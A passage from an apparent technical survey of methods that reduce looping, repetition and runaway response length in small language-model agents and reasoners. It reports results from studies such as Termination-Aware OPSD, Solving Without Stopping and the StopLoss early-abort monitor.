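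A separate SFT stage after preference training does not directly train the model to avoid loops. Its demonstrations may even contain loops, since about 15 per cent of Qwen3-8B's looping runs in another sample solved their task. The evidence therefore favours putting preference training after SFT when developers use both, but it comes from one small model.

### Repetition within a single turn

Other methods target text that repeats within one output, which is a different fault from repeating a tool call. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred agent models whose developers applied Final Token Preference Optimization after SFT and before reinforcement learning. They started from the K2 Horizon models, the smaller of which had already gone through a short stage of the same method to remove degenerate repetition. The order of training stages in *Jais 3* loosely resembles the one that worked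 for DeLoop, but the tasks and methods differ.

*Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (He, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematical reasoning without tools. Its method, Termination-Aware OPSD, extends on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which a model learns from a frozen copy of itself that is also given the reference solution. The copy scores text that the model wrote, so training covers the model's own mistakes.

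They add two terms to the loss. Stop/Continue Distillation adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that end a response and trains the student to match the teacher's total at each position. This separates the choice to stop from the choice of words, much as Brown and colleagues' split does. The other term penalises repetition. The researchers collect responses in which a passage appears at least three times, and train the student against part of the third copy. For each token with probability $p$ in that copy, the loss is

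$$
-\log(1-p)
$$

A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 0.11. In standard SFT, these two values are swapped.

The terms had different effects on Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over three sets of competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 22.99% | 7.55% |
| With Stop/Continue Distillation | 26.34% | 6.46% |
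| With the repetition penalty | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| With both | 27.82% | 4.77% |

Stop/Continue Distillation produced most of the gain in accuracy, while the repetition penalty produced most of the reduction in responses cut off at the limit. So an agent that hits the limit less often isn't necessarily much better at its task. More responses hit the limit with both terms than with the repetition penalty alone, perhaps because Stop/Continue Distillation often teaches the model to keep going.

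The method also reduced early stopping. On one set of problems, short wrong answers to questions the teacher could solve fell from 12.8 to 3.1 per cent of responses. He and colleagues had earlier let the teacher continue 93 short wrong answers, and it corrected 34 of them. But the teacher had read the solution, so this doesn't show that the student could have corrected them alone.

### Whether cut-off runs already held the answer

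*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) checks whether responses that hit the limit already contained the answer. The responses are again reasoning text without tool calls. The researchers first used SFT to train three small Qwen3 models on short worked solutions, then trained the models on their own solutions to mathematics problems, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

They searched the cut-off responses for the correct answer, using only problems whose answer has at least three digits and doesn't appear in the question. To estimate how often a match would occur by chance, they also searched the same responses for the answers to other problems.

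| Student | Presents any answer | Contains the correct value | Chance match | Ends in a repeated line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 6.6% | 21.1% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| 1.7B | 5.5% | 29.8% | 4.3% | 19.7% |
| 0.6B | 10.7% | 24.0% | 3.7% | 27.6% |

Between a fifth and a third of these responses contained the correct value, though the model may not have recognised it as the answer. The value typically appeared within about the first fifth of the text, and the model then wrote more than 20,000 further characters. Most of the cut-off responses weren't repeating one line at the end, so many would probably still be cut off if loops were removed.

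Similarly, forcing a model to stop reasoning and answer can recover an answer it was able to find, but rarely produces a correct answer to a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers gave a released 0.6B model a short period of the same training, took its cut-off responses, added the token that ends the reasoning, and let the model answer. It was right 36.4 per cent of the time on problems that the original model had solved in at least three of four attempts, and 4.9 per cent of the time on problems that the original had never solved.

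The study also shows that training on a model's own output doesn't automatically teach it to stop. Within the first ten training steps, the share of responses in which the 4B student ended its reasoning fell from 61.7 to 21.1 per cent. Where a student had stopped, the teacher usually assigned stopping a high probability too. But at every point in a typical response that ran on, the teacher assigned stopping a probability of at most about one in ten million. Training therefore reinforced the stops students already made and added almost none to the responses that ran on.

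DeLoop avoids this difficulty by taking the better action from the agent's own run instead of asking a teacher what to do in a state the teacher wouldn't have reached.

The preceding SFT also mattered. When the students first learned from the teacher's own solutions, which averaged 4,809 tokens instead of 1,530, their responses filled the 7,168-token limit from the start of the later training. After this training, the 1.7B and 0.6B students never finished a response in the tests. The 1.7B student presented an average of 185.5 answers per response and the 0.6B student 150.3, like an agent that states the answer in every turn and keeps calling tools. In 43.7 per cent of the responses where the 1.7B student presented a correct answer, its last answer was wrong.

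### Ending a run from outside

A separate program can end runs that the agent is unlikely to complete. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on finished runs by software-repair agents to predict failure. They labelled every excerpt from a failed run "abort" and gave excerpts from successful runs labels for continuing or delivering the result. The "abort" labels are crude because an agent in a failed run might still have recovered if it had acted differently.

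The monitor checks a new run after the fifth tool step and every third step after that. It reads the step count and the three most recent actions with their results, and estimates the probability of failure. If the estimate is above a set threshold, it ends the run. Unlike the autorater that Choi and colleagues tested, it doesn't force an answer or check whether the agent has enough information, and unlike Budget Tracker, it gives the agent no information.

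Liang and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying complete runs and calculating what would have happened if it had cut them short. On one set of repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna, it would have kept 99.0 per cent of the successful runs but stopped only 5.0 per cent of the failing ones. The cost per solved task would have fallen by 4.5 per cent.

On a harder set, the cost per solved task fell by 24.2 per cent, but the monitor stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded and only 30 of the 69 that would have failed. Total spending fell to about 55 per cent of the original, and the number of solved tasks fell to 72 per cent. The monitor saved money because the runs it stopped were expensive, though most would have succeeded.

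Ending a run this way can't increase the number of tasks solved. The agent's parameters stay the same, so it is just as likely to get stuck if it restarts from the same situation. It could use the saved compute for another attempt, but that helps only on tasks it can sometimes solve.

Chen and colleagues had the scaffold end a run as soon as it detected that Qwen3-8B was stuck in a loop. The share of solved tasks fell from 25.1 to 21.7 per cent, presumably because some of those runs would have recovered.

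The researchers also tried blocking repeated calls and returning the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3 per cent of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8 per cent without the blocker, and it solved about as many tasks as before. DeLoop reduced such proposals to 13.6 per cent of tasks. In a single test run with both DeLoop and the blocker, the agent looped in 1.3 per cent of tasks and solved 27.7 per cent.
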